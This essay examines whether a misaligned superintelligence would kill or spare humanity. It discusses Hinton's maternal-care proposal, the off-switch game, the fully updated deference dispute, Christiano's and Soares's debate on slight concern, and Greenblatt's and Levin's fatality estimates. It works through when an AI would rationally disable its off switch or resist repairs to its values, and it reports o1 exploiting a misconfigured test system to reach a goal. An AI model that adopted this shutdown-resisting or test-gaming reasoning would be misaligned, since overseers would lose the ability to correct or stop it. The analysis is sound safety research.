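Hinton expects a superintelligence to develop two subgoals very quickly, staying alive and getting more control, according to Fortune. This is instrumental convergence again. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him telling the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that nobody would have to build in an instinct for survival. He does not expect a superintelligence to become caring on its own.

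In September 2026 Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He suggested that a moderately intelligent one would get rid of the people, while a really smart one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted people to have a better world to live in. But an AI can know what people meant without caring about it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying of today's systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal someone gives them.

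Like Musk, Hinton is proposing a final goal for engineers to build in, so his proposal gives no reason to expect that a misaligned AI would spare people anyway. Care has one clear advantage over curiosity because it can attach to particular individuals. A mother doesn't want to swap her baby for a livelier one, but a curious AI might swap humans for something more interesting.

### How parents came to care

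The maternal care Hinton has in mind evolved over millions of years. A gene that makes a mother feed and protect her baby has at least an even chance of being in the baby too, so her care helps the gene survive. This process gave mothers several mechanisms that work together. Hinton mentions that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for being nice to it, and that she genuinely cares about it.

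These mechanisms respond to signals that can mislead. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, even when the chick has grown larger than the warbler, partly because the chick's begging call sounds like a whole brood. Animal parents also withdraw care when it no longer benefits them. Many birds let the weakest chick starve in a bad year, and a stressed hamster may eat her litter. Hinton points out that human mothers want the best even for a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are. That is true of a great many mothers, but it is parental care at its best, and engineers would have to copy it without the tendency to be misled or to withdraw care.

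An AI shares no genes with its makers, so its care would have to come from training. It would have to respond to how people are really faring, or it might devote itself to a machine that shows perfect signs of human contentment, much as the warbler feeds a cuckoo chick. It would also have to care more about people than about itself, as Hinton specifies, and to care about all of them at once. Hinton is impatient with talk of aligning AI with human values, because people's values conflict. He compares it to drawing a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles. An AI that cared for eight billion people would face the same difficulty, but it could at least keep them all alive while they disagreed.

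Nobody knows how to train such an AI. Hinton said he didn't know how to do it technically, according to Entrepreneur, though he considered the work vital. He favours choosing training data more carefully, but expects this to solve only part of the problem. He wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and he thinks companies shouldn't train models on them either. Evolution could also fail many times, since mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants, but engineers may not survive many superintelligences whose care is defective.

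Boran summarises a more basic objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard. Human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. A machine could at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave once its incentives change.

The point about chemistry doesn't seem decisive. Whether people survive depends on what the AI does, and a system without hormones could still reliably choose whatever keeps people well, just as an AI can investigate things without feeling curious. The point about incentives is much harder to answer, and it would apply whatever the machine was made of. Training rewards caring behaviour, and an AI that wanted only its trainers' approval would behave the same way for as long as it needed that approval.

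Boran also calls the proposal sexist, because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women, and notes that critics regard maternal instinct as partly a myth. Fathers look after babies too, so Hinton could drop the word "maternal" without losing much. Adoptive parents may be his best example, since they show that devotion to a child doesn't require shared genes.

### Would a caring AI keep caring?

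A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code and remove any care for people that engineers had built in. Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to. If you offered to turn off a mother's maternal instincts, he says, she would probably refuse, because she would realise how bad this would be for the baby.

The reasoning is the same as for the chess robot that resists learning to enjoy checkers. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. An AI that cares about people can predict that it would let them come to harm if it stopped caring. It already counts that harm as bad, so it leaves its code alone. This is a good answer to the common worry that a superintelligence would outgrow what its makers taught it. It would need a motive to drop the goal of caring for people, and that goal gives it a reason not to.

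Unfortunately, the same argument implies that an AI would also preserve mistakes in its values. Suppose engineers want an AI that cares how people's lives go, but build one that cares how contented people look. When they try to repair it, it will resist, because the repaired version would do worse by its present standards. Hinton's argument is therefore reassuring only if the engineers get the care right before the AI is strong enough to refuse repairs.

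The argument also covers only changes the AI makes on purpose and whose results it predicts correctly. Further training could erode its care without its consent. It might fail to pass that care on to a successor it builds. It might also face cases nobody thought of, such as having to decide whether a scanned brain is a person it should care about.

Hinton's illustration conflates a feeling with a goal. He asks whether a mother would like to stop being annoyed by babies crying, and expects most to say no. Many exhausted parents would say yes, provided someone still fed the baby. An AI could likewise delete its distress at human suffering and still want people to thrive. But if that distress were its only motive for helping people, it would have a reason to delete the distress, and it would then stop caring about them.

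In Las Vegas Hinton said only that "most" of the AI mothers would want to keep the instinct. He relies on them to restrain any rogue mother, since he thinks only another superintelligence could. That would work only if the caring mothers were stronger and noticed in time. In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he himself questioned whether developers could make AI protective in a way that would last once it could modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasted the mother with a tiger cub that grows up and devours the family. Hinton still saw no alternative, telling The Telegraph that "we're toast" unless AI really cares about people.

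### Care that takes charge

A mother who loves her baby feeds it when it cries, but she doesn't take orders from it. She decides when it sleeps and takes the scissors away. The baby strongly influences what she is trying to achieve but has very little say in how she does it. If a superintelligence cared for people in this way, they would survive, but they would have about as much say in their future as a baby has.

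Hinton accepts much of this. In the September 2026 interview that Ma reports, he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done". Building in care doesn't remove the two subgoals he expects by default, because a mother has good reason to stay alive and in charge for her baby's sake.

Boran reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is mainly about what kind of life people would have, but it also bears on survival, because a guardian that overrules people for their own good will also do so when it is wrong about what is good for them. Real parents make such mistakes too, but their children eventually grow up and can argue with them as equals, whereas humanity would never catch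 up with a superintelligence.

### The off-switch game

A different line of research asks how to build an AI that would want people to stop it when it was wrong. The best-known attempt is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016). The paper proposes removing a robot's usual reason for disabling its off switch by making the robot pursue whatever the human wants, while leaving it unsure what that is.

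The game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether *U*, the action's value to the human, is positive or negative. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the human can tell whether the action is good for her. She allows it when *U* is above 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so deferring yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Write E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot ignores her, the best it can do is act or switch itself off, whichever is better on average. Its gain from deferring is therefore

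E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is never less than either *U* or 0. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might also be bad.

For example, say the robot gives a 60 percent chance to *U* = +10 and a 40 percent chance to *U* = −20. Acting yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If it defers, the human lets it act when *U* is +10 and switches it off when *U* is −20, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore expects 6 more from leaving the switch alone than from switching itself off, its next-best option, although nobody has programmed it to be obedient.

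The robot defers because it can learn something about *U* from the human's choice. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would yield some mixture of *U* and 0, which could never be more than the robot would get from the better of acting and shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike, which also stops the robot but gives it no information about *U*.

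Hinton dismisses off switches because, as he told Zhao, a superintelligence would persuade whoever held the switch not to use it, by explaining that without the AI the electricity would fail and the world would starve. But a robot playing the off-switch game would be worse off if it deceived the human, because it could no longer learn from her decision whether the action was good.

### How deference fades

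Now suppose the robot has learned more, and gives a 99 percent chance to +10 and a 1 percent chance to −20. Acting at once yields 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. Deferring to a human who never errs yields 9.9, which is still slightly better. But if she makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, blocking some good actions and allowing a few bad ones, deferring yields only about 9.4. The robot then does better, by the human's own standards, if it disables the switch.

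With the same stakes of +10 and −20, the human has to be more and more reliable as the robot grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Best result without the human | Result of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

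At 60 percent confidence, the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong two times in five. At 99.9 percent, it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than once in 500 decisions. A superintelligence would often be extremely confident, perhaps with good reason, and it would know roughly how often people are wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a robot that is certain of *U* does best by deferring only if the human is perfectly rational. They also work out what happens when the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The gain from deferring is then

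Δ = σ² × *R* − |μ| × *P*.

Here *R* measures how strongly the human's permission depends on whether the action is good, and *P* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the only term in favour of deferring.

Later work has made the model more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of human mistakes, not just a bell curve, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) rebuilds the game on different foundations but notes the same weakness. A robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure what the human wants and knows she is irrational.

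Engineers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but that would make it less useful. In the original paper's calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If it is more uncertain than that, it defers more and achieves less, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. A company selling AI would therefore be under pressure to choose the more confident version.

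Sometimes people shouldn't be able to switch a machine off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and argue that the car shouldn't let the child turn it off. Hinton's proposal puts humanity in the toddler's position. If people are like babies beside a superintelligence, then an AI that wants the best for them has little reason to let them stop it, and the hope for a caring AI conflicts with the hope for a deferential one.

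### An AI with no reason to defer

The robot in the game already aims to maximise *U*, the value to the human. The 2025 paper on signalling sets out the principles behind this approach: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The argument for deference depends on the first of these principles. Suppose the chess robot assigns a value of 10 to an evening of chess and estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner will let it play. Asking permission yields 6 on average, and disabling the switch yields 10. The robot could learn what its owner wants by asking, but that information has no value in its calculation. An indifferent AI is in the same position, so the off-switch game gives it no reason to obey people or keep them alive.

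Engineers would have to build the deferential robot, just as they would have to build Hinton's maternal AI. Alexander, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), doubts that they know how, because modern AI learns by trial and reward, and that process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about what a person wants. Russell replied that future systems might combine this kind of learning with methods that are easier to program, as the game-playing program AlphaZero already does. Yudkowsky granted that such programs can pursue a well-defined goal inside a game whose rules the programmers know. But he said nobody knows how to make one pursue real paperclips rather than a picture of paperclips on a webcam.

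People also don't have a well-defined *U* for a robot to discover. Alexander rewrote his post several times and wonders whether an AI studying his behaviour would conclude that he likes to write and delete articles while cursing at the keyboard. Someone has to give the AI rules for inferring what people want from what they do, and those rules may be wrong.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention at the end of their paper that the game leaves out an option, even for a robot that aims at what people want. If the robot can learn about *U* in some other way, it might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. In the 60 percent example, deferring to a human who errs 5 percent of the time yields 5.3. A robot that could discover the right answer by reading, watching people and asking questions would get 6, minus whatever it loses by finding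 out. If it loses less than 0.7, it should disable the switch first and investigate afterwards.

Yudkowsky built on this to raise an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot does no great harm if it finds out what people really want and then does it. But if it has the wrong rules for inferring what they want, it will learn everything it can, settle on the wrong goal, and have no more reason to consult anyone.

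Alexander explains the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its makers realise that it cares about their taste in colours and nothing else, and they rush to switch it off. They argue that, since it isn't sure about the colour, it should by its own standards let them take over. They would fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour. The AI instead asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills them all and makes red paperclips.

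The AI in this story was uncertain, as Russell recommends, but only about the colour, so nothing its makers did could convince it that paperclips were a mistake. An AI could also become dangerous before it finished learning. If it could foresee that it would one day know all it needed, it would have a reason to resist being switched off today.

Russell thinks the objection misunderstands the proposal. In his reply to Alexander, he argued that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given it starting beliefs that ruled out everything else. An AI with broader starting beliefs would gradually converge on what people want, and would act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. He added that continuing to observe is itself an action, so nobody needs to stop the AI from observing if that is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it might do harm, for example by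 blocking a railway line, the AI has the usual reason to ask first. And if the AI ended up slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that, with any rule people now know how to write down, this average would be so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. He allows that a good enough rule may exist and would probably be much simpler than a full description of human values. An AI with that rule would still prevent people from switching it off, but it wouldn't need an off switch.

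Alexander declined to pick a winner, but he found that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody could correct. On the question of deference alone, Yudkowsky seems to be right. The approach guarantees only that the AI will be uncertain at first, and gives it no reason to keep deferring once it has learned what it can. Russell's remark about 99.9 percent only gives us a reason not to mind losing the off switch.

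Russell's position is stronger on survival than the paperclip story suggests, because few things about people are easier to learn than that they don't want to be killed. An AI would need very odd rules of inference to learn their favourite colour and miss that. It is more likely to misjudge what a good life consists of. Alexander notes that a great deal of heroin, or an electric current through the reward centre, would probably be the best way to increase the signs of reward in his brain. An AI that mistook those signs for his wishes might keep him alive indefinitely, and it would have no reason to stop when he asked.

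## Slight concern for humans: the dispute between Christiano and Soares

Musk and Hinton want engineers to give a superintelligence a strong motive for keeping people alive. Paul Christiano thinks a very weak motive might be enough, and that an AI could easily end up with one by accident. He argued this in 2023 in a comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*

Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. But he thought Soares was writing as though the chance were 99 percent, without saying how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that an AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by keeping humans alive. If the share is that small, even a slight preference for or against human survival would matter more to the AI's decision than anything it could make from people's atoms.

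Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, has since tried to put probabilities on the whole argument. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die, with a one-in-four chance of extinction.

### What sparing people would cost

Sunlight is the easiest part of the cost to calculate. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres at a distance *d* of 149.6 million kilometres. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled that far it covers a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth's share is

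π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for Earth would give up that much of the Sun's output. Once it had spread through the galaxy, it would be giving up a tiny part of the light of one star among a hundred billion.

The AI would probably lose more from delay, because it would have to slow its industrial growth, or stop it for a while, to keep the climate survivable. Christiano guesses that the delay would be about a month, but he thinks it would be more like hours or days if a superintelligence advanced as quickly as Soares expects.

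Some cosmology turns this delay into a share of the AI's resources. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could only ever reach places now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so a year's delay loses

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

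of everything the AI could ever have reached. A month loses about one part in 66 billion, which is well within Christiano's range, and a day loses about one part in two trillion. The calculation assumes that the AI is patient, so that it cares as much about galaxies it will reach in billions of years as about what it gets next week.

The length of the delay depends on how much the AI preserves. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that leaving Earth habitable and doing more of its growth in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of its resources.

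The AI could save time by boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then resume expanding. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. Keeping people alive in the shelters would take very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing food wastes most of the energy used, but there would still be plenty left.

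Scanning everyone's brain and keeping only the scans might take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total by Greenblatt's estimate. But the AI would have to round people up for scanning too, and he thinks the delay would be similar. An AI with any wish to respect what people want would therefore save little by scanning them against their will. It would save more by not preserving the oceans and forests, so people might survive an AI with very slight concern for them and still lose nearly everything else on the planet.

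### The billionaire and the $77

Christiano also puts the cost in money. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. He argues that humanity would spend much more than $100 a year on odd causes, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. An AI with similarly varied tastes might well spend that much on humans.

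The best-known reply to the argument that a superintelligence would spare Earth because doing so would take so little of its resources is Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Yudkowsky compares the superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire who had about $170 billion at the time. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. If he did send it, his wanting to would explain the gift much more than his wealth would.

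Yudkowsky was writing against accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some of them say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. His reply seems right, because the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to want people to live. But the reply doesn't refute Christiano, who thinks the AI might want this a little. If it does, it matters a great deal that sparing people would take only a small share of the AI's resources.

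Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, argued about whether Arnault was a good example. One noted that he had given about $100 million to charity, so it would have been right to predict that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate. Another replied that he gives to causes he chooses, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that you aren't one of them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the essay. If Arnault gave $77 each to random things, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. An AI with a random collection of small preferences would therefore be very unlikely to have one for humans.

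But people would hardly be a random cause to an AI that they had built and trained on their own writing. One reader suggested a closer comparison, in which you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault took it over against your will and built it up until it made $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. The reader expected the real Arnault to agree, but admitted that a superintelligence might not. This fits better than a stranger asking for money, because people would be asking to keep something they already have.

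Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He thinks companies will keep building more driven systems because those are more useful, and that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program, with a command that printed the secret text it was looking for. Such persistence makes a model more useful, but a persistent worker can also have scruples, so the test is weak evidence about whether a driven AI would care about people.

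### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano's main evidence that slight concern is common comes from humans. He thinks people would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. He sees no reason to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind than people, though he doesn't claim it would be as kind. Minds produced by messy processes tend to have many different preferences, and the more they have, the better the chance that one of them favours people. Training also creates little pressure to remove a kindness that uses almost no resources. Christiano could see the chance of slight concern being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

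In reply, Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that helped make people kind. Early humans had to trade favours, for example, and weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what. An AI would not share this history. Christiano thinks the length of the list supports his side. Kindness would probably be rare if it had needed one freak accident, but if ten separate things each added a little, another kind of mind would probably have some causes of kindness of its own. For example, an AI learns from the writing of people who value kindness, and its trainers reward it for treating people well.

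This is a good reply to the claim that kindness is a fluke, but it doesn't show that an AI's kindness would last. In the original post, Soares says that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means concern that would remain once the AI had become as capable as it could be and had thought through what it wanted. An early model could easily have some fondness for people and lose it later. Further training could remove it if kindness became a real handicap on the tasks the AI was learning. Or the AI could keep the fondness and find something that satisfied it better than living people do.

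Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. If the AI acted on this by building an improved imitation of humanity, he would still count the original humans as dead.

Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish within a fixed energy budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might put scanned minds into a simulation and leave them alone, so that whoever first learned to control the simulation became dictator forever. Yudkowsky and Soares use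 these examples to show how many ways an AI could care a little about humans without giving them a future they would want, not to predict what an AI would do.

Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound much harder than it is. When someone strongly objects to being helped in a particular way, people usually try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human preferences to notice that people object to dying. Soares said the exchange made him somewhat more likely to expect an AI to keep existing people alive and warp them to suit its preferences. He still thought that fulfilling people's wishes could easily ruin them, just as many teenagers would commit themselves forever to a foolish philosophy if they could.

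Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about killing, because an AI that cared at all about what people wanted would be very unlikely to miss that they want to live. Soares's examples are more convincing as warnings about the life people would lead if they were spared. They also show why it matters what the AI cares about. An AI that cares about the people who now exist has a reason to listen to their objections, while one that likes human-shaped things in general has no such reason and may prefer an imitation.

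### A share of everything, or a fixed amount

An AI could care about existing people and still decide that keeping them alive would take too many resources. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the example of a shopper choosing fruit. If he valued a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, he would buy only peaches rather than spend 1 percent of his money on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people in it to the same world without them, and still use all its resources for things it valued more.

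An AI with a few billion galaxies in reach would give up several galaxies if it gave up a billionth of them. Even one part in 66 billion, the share it would lose by delaying a month, comes to several billion stars. Suppose the AI's values add up, so that two stars are worth twice as much to it as one. It would then need much more than slight concern to spare humanity, because it would have to value people's survival more than whatever it could make from several billion stars.

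Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, in which the AI would give up about a billionth of whatever it had, however rich it became. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence, because the AI would have to share the human habit of ignoring large numbers.

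This disagreement seems to explain much of the gap between the two sides. Christiano's tiny percentages sound reassuring if an AI gives each of its values a share of its resources, but they are nearly irrelevant if it compares sparing humanity with the best other use of the same stars. People do both, since they give a share of their income to charity but compare prices when they shop.

One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that an AI might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, even if it had no urge to create humans where there were none. If the AI treated this respect as a limit on its actions rather than as a preference to weigh against others, it would never consider whether people's atoms had a better use. Many human moral rules work this way, including the rule against killing someone for their organs. But nobody knows whether a superintelligence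 would keep such a rule after working out how many stars it would give up by following it.

### When slight concern fails

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a small motive to spare people wouldn't be enough to save them from the AI's industrial expansion. The AI might be impatient, for instance. If it discounts the future by 5 percent a year, as a human investor might, it would lose about 0.4 percent of everything it values by waiting a month, nearly 300 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would lose. Slight concern for humans would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt adds that most impatient AIs would also have less to gain from a takeover, especially a slow one, and would be more willing to make a deal with humans instead.

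Competition could have the same effect even if every AI were patient. Suppose two AIs have equal industry, which doubles every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, the other ends up twice as big, and the first AI's share of the total falls from a half to a third. The world has lost almost nothing, but the AI that stopped has lost a lot and may now lose a war. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Neither AI would fall behind if both agreed to stop together, so Greenblatt counts competition as a danger only if they can't coordinate.

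Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. This makes slight concern for humans more useful on his view than on Christiano's, because an AI with no rivals and nothing to fear from humans could be kind to them without endangering itself. Soares is still pessimistic because he doubts that the AI would have any suitable concern.

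People might also die during the takeover. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. But a weaker AI might find it hard to make people harmless without killing them, or might carry out threats to make them back down. Slight concern for humans wouldn't stop it from killing them if sparing them meant a real risk of losing.

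Greenblatt doesn't think an AI takeover has to kill many people. Human coups often kill few, and early killings could provoke a stronger response while the AI was still gaining power. He cites *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the AIs kill people at the end, when doing so barely affects their success. Other commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule over and foreigners to trade with, and that an AI might want neither.

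That weakens the comparison, though an AI might also want human allies for a while. One commenter feared that an AI's quickest route to power would be to start a nuclear war and rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guessed that this would kill less than a quarter of humanity. If he is right, nuclear war would be a poor way to exterminate people, but an AI might still choose it to gain power.

An AI could also want people to survive but never get around to saving them. Organisations have thousands of tiny priorities that they never act on, because somebody has to notice each one and arrange it. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely for an AI that is already managing a huge industrial expansion. Cruelty is a more worrying possibility. A commenter on the sunlight essay asked why an AI with a one-in-a-trillion preference for protecting weak creatures couldn't also have a one-in-a-trillion preference for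 watching its enemies suffer. If tiny preferences decide what happens to people, the cruel ones matter too. The commenter thought he might rather die than be subject to an AI's mixture of tiny preferences.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's calculation begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive. He gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive, either because they cared about people or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, would reward them for it. If such a motive fails 20 percent of the time, the chance that people are safe from the expansion is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.

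He then makes two small adjustments. He gives perhaps a 30 percent chance to a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome the obstacles a small one faces. This lowers the failure rate from 20 to about 15 percent. He also allows that the AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, and estimates two other causes of death separately.

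| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large fraction of humanity | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. Together, the three causes give a little under a 25 percent chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, or scans them against their will in a way they wouldn't accept on reflection.

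The 85 percent matters most, and much of it depends on rewards from others rather than on kindness. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that rewards from others would lead them to do so, provided that the AIs cared about such rewards and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these reasons were independent, the chance that at least one would hold would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 percent. Greenblatt agrees that they are correlated, so this is only a rough check on the 85 percent.

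Without the rewards, if the AI's own concern were the only possible motive, the 85 percent would fall to 35. With a 15 percent failure rate, the chance that this concern would save people from industrial expansion would be 0.35 × 0.85, or about 30 percent. So someone could agree with Greenblatt about how likely AIs are to be kind and still expect most people to die.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and he has revised his estimates several times. Before writing the notes, he first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then lowered it to about 20 percent. After publishing them, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25 to about 35 percent. One reader of the Redwood Research version accepted the structure of his argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have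 even a small motive to spare people. The estimate is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### Levin's higher figure

John Clark Levin, who thinks highly of Greenblatt's work, published a much gloomier estimate in 2026. If AI takes over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. He derived this from probabilities that also cover futures without a takeover. He gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of humanity alive in something like a zoo. He gives an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent.

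The 89 percent figure follows from these numbers if no takeover falls into the mildest group. Takeovers then make up 29 + 8 = 37 percent of all futures. If the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is (29 + 4)/37, or 89 percent. Levin therefore seems to assign almost no probability to a takeover that kills hardly anyone, while Greenblatt thinks one is quite possible.

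Levin expects that if the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He thinks only an AI with an oddly exact level of concern for humans would take over without killing people and then let billions die from its industry. He also thinks human defences would work fairly well until they collapsed. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic, for example, but once they are full and the drug factories have closed, deaths can rise more than tenfold.

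He compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill about half the passengers. But a crash subjects everyone on board to similar forces at once, whereas humanity is spread across a planet. Plagues and wars have often killed a large part of a population but not all of it. A stronger reason to expect extreme outcomes is that an AI able to kill four billion people could probably kill eight billion, unless it had some reason to stop.

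Levin also doubts that a rogue superintelligence would even consider how much it would lose by sparing people. Today's AI systems often defy humans when they lapse into a deluded or malicious persona, he says, and a superintelligence might do something similar. It could then kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests. Greenblatt accepts that AIs could be irrational but thinks the competition to build capable systems would weed out most of the obvious kinds of irrationality. Levin's argument is worrying because a deranged AI could kill people even if it would lose nothing by sparing them. But an AI too irrational to notice an easy way of getting what it wants may also have trouble taking over the world, especially against the resistance Levin expects.

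### Surviving without control

Greenblatt and Levin both think their disagreement makes little difference to what people should do. Whichever of them is right, humanity would lose control of its future, and a great many people might die. Christiano likewise considers the chance that billions will die unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent, and says he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation, not just surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy for people to live happily in a terrarium when they could have filled the stars with life.

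Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion under Soares's post and agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, thinks the difference matters more than this. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with distant galaxies. If it is false that they will almost certainly die, telling them so could frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise care less about. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone and doubted that most people, on reflection, would care mainly about themselves and their loved ones.

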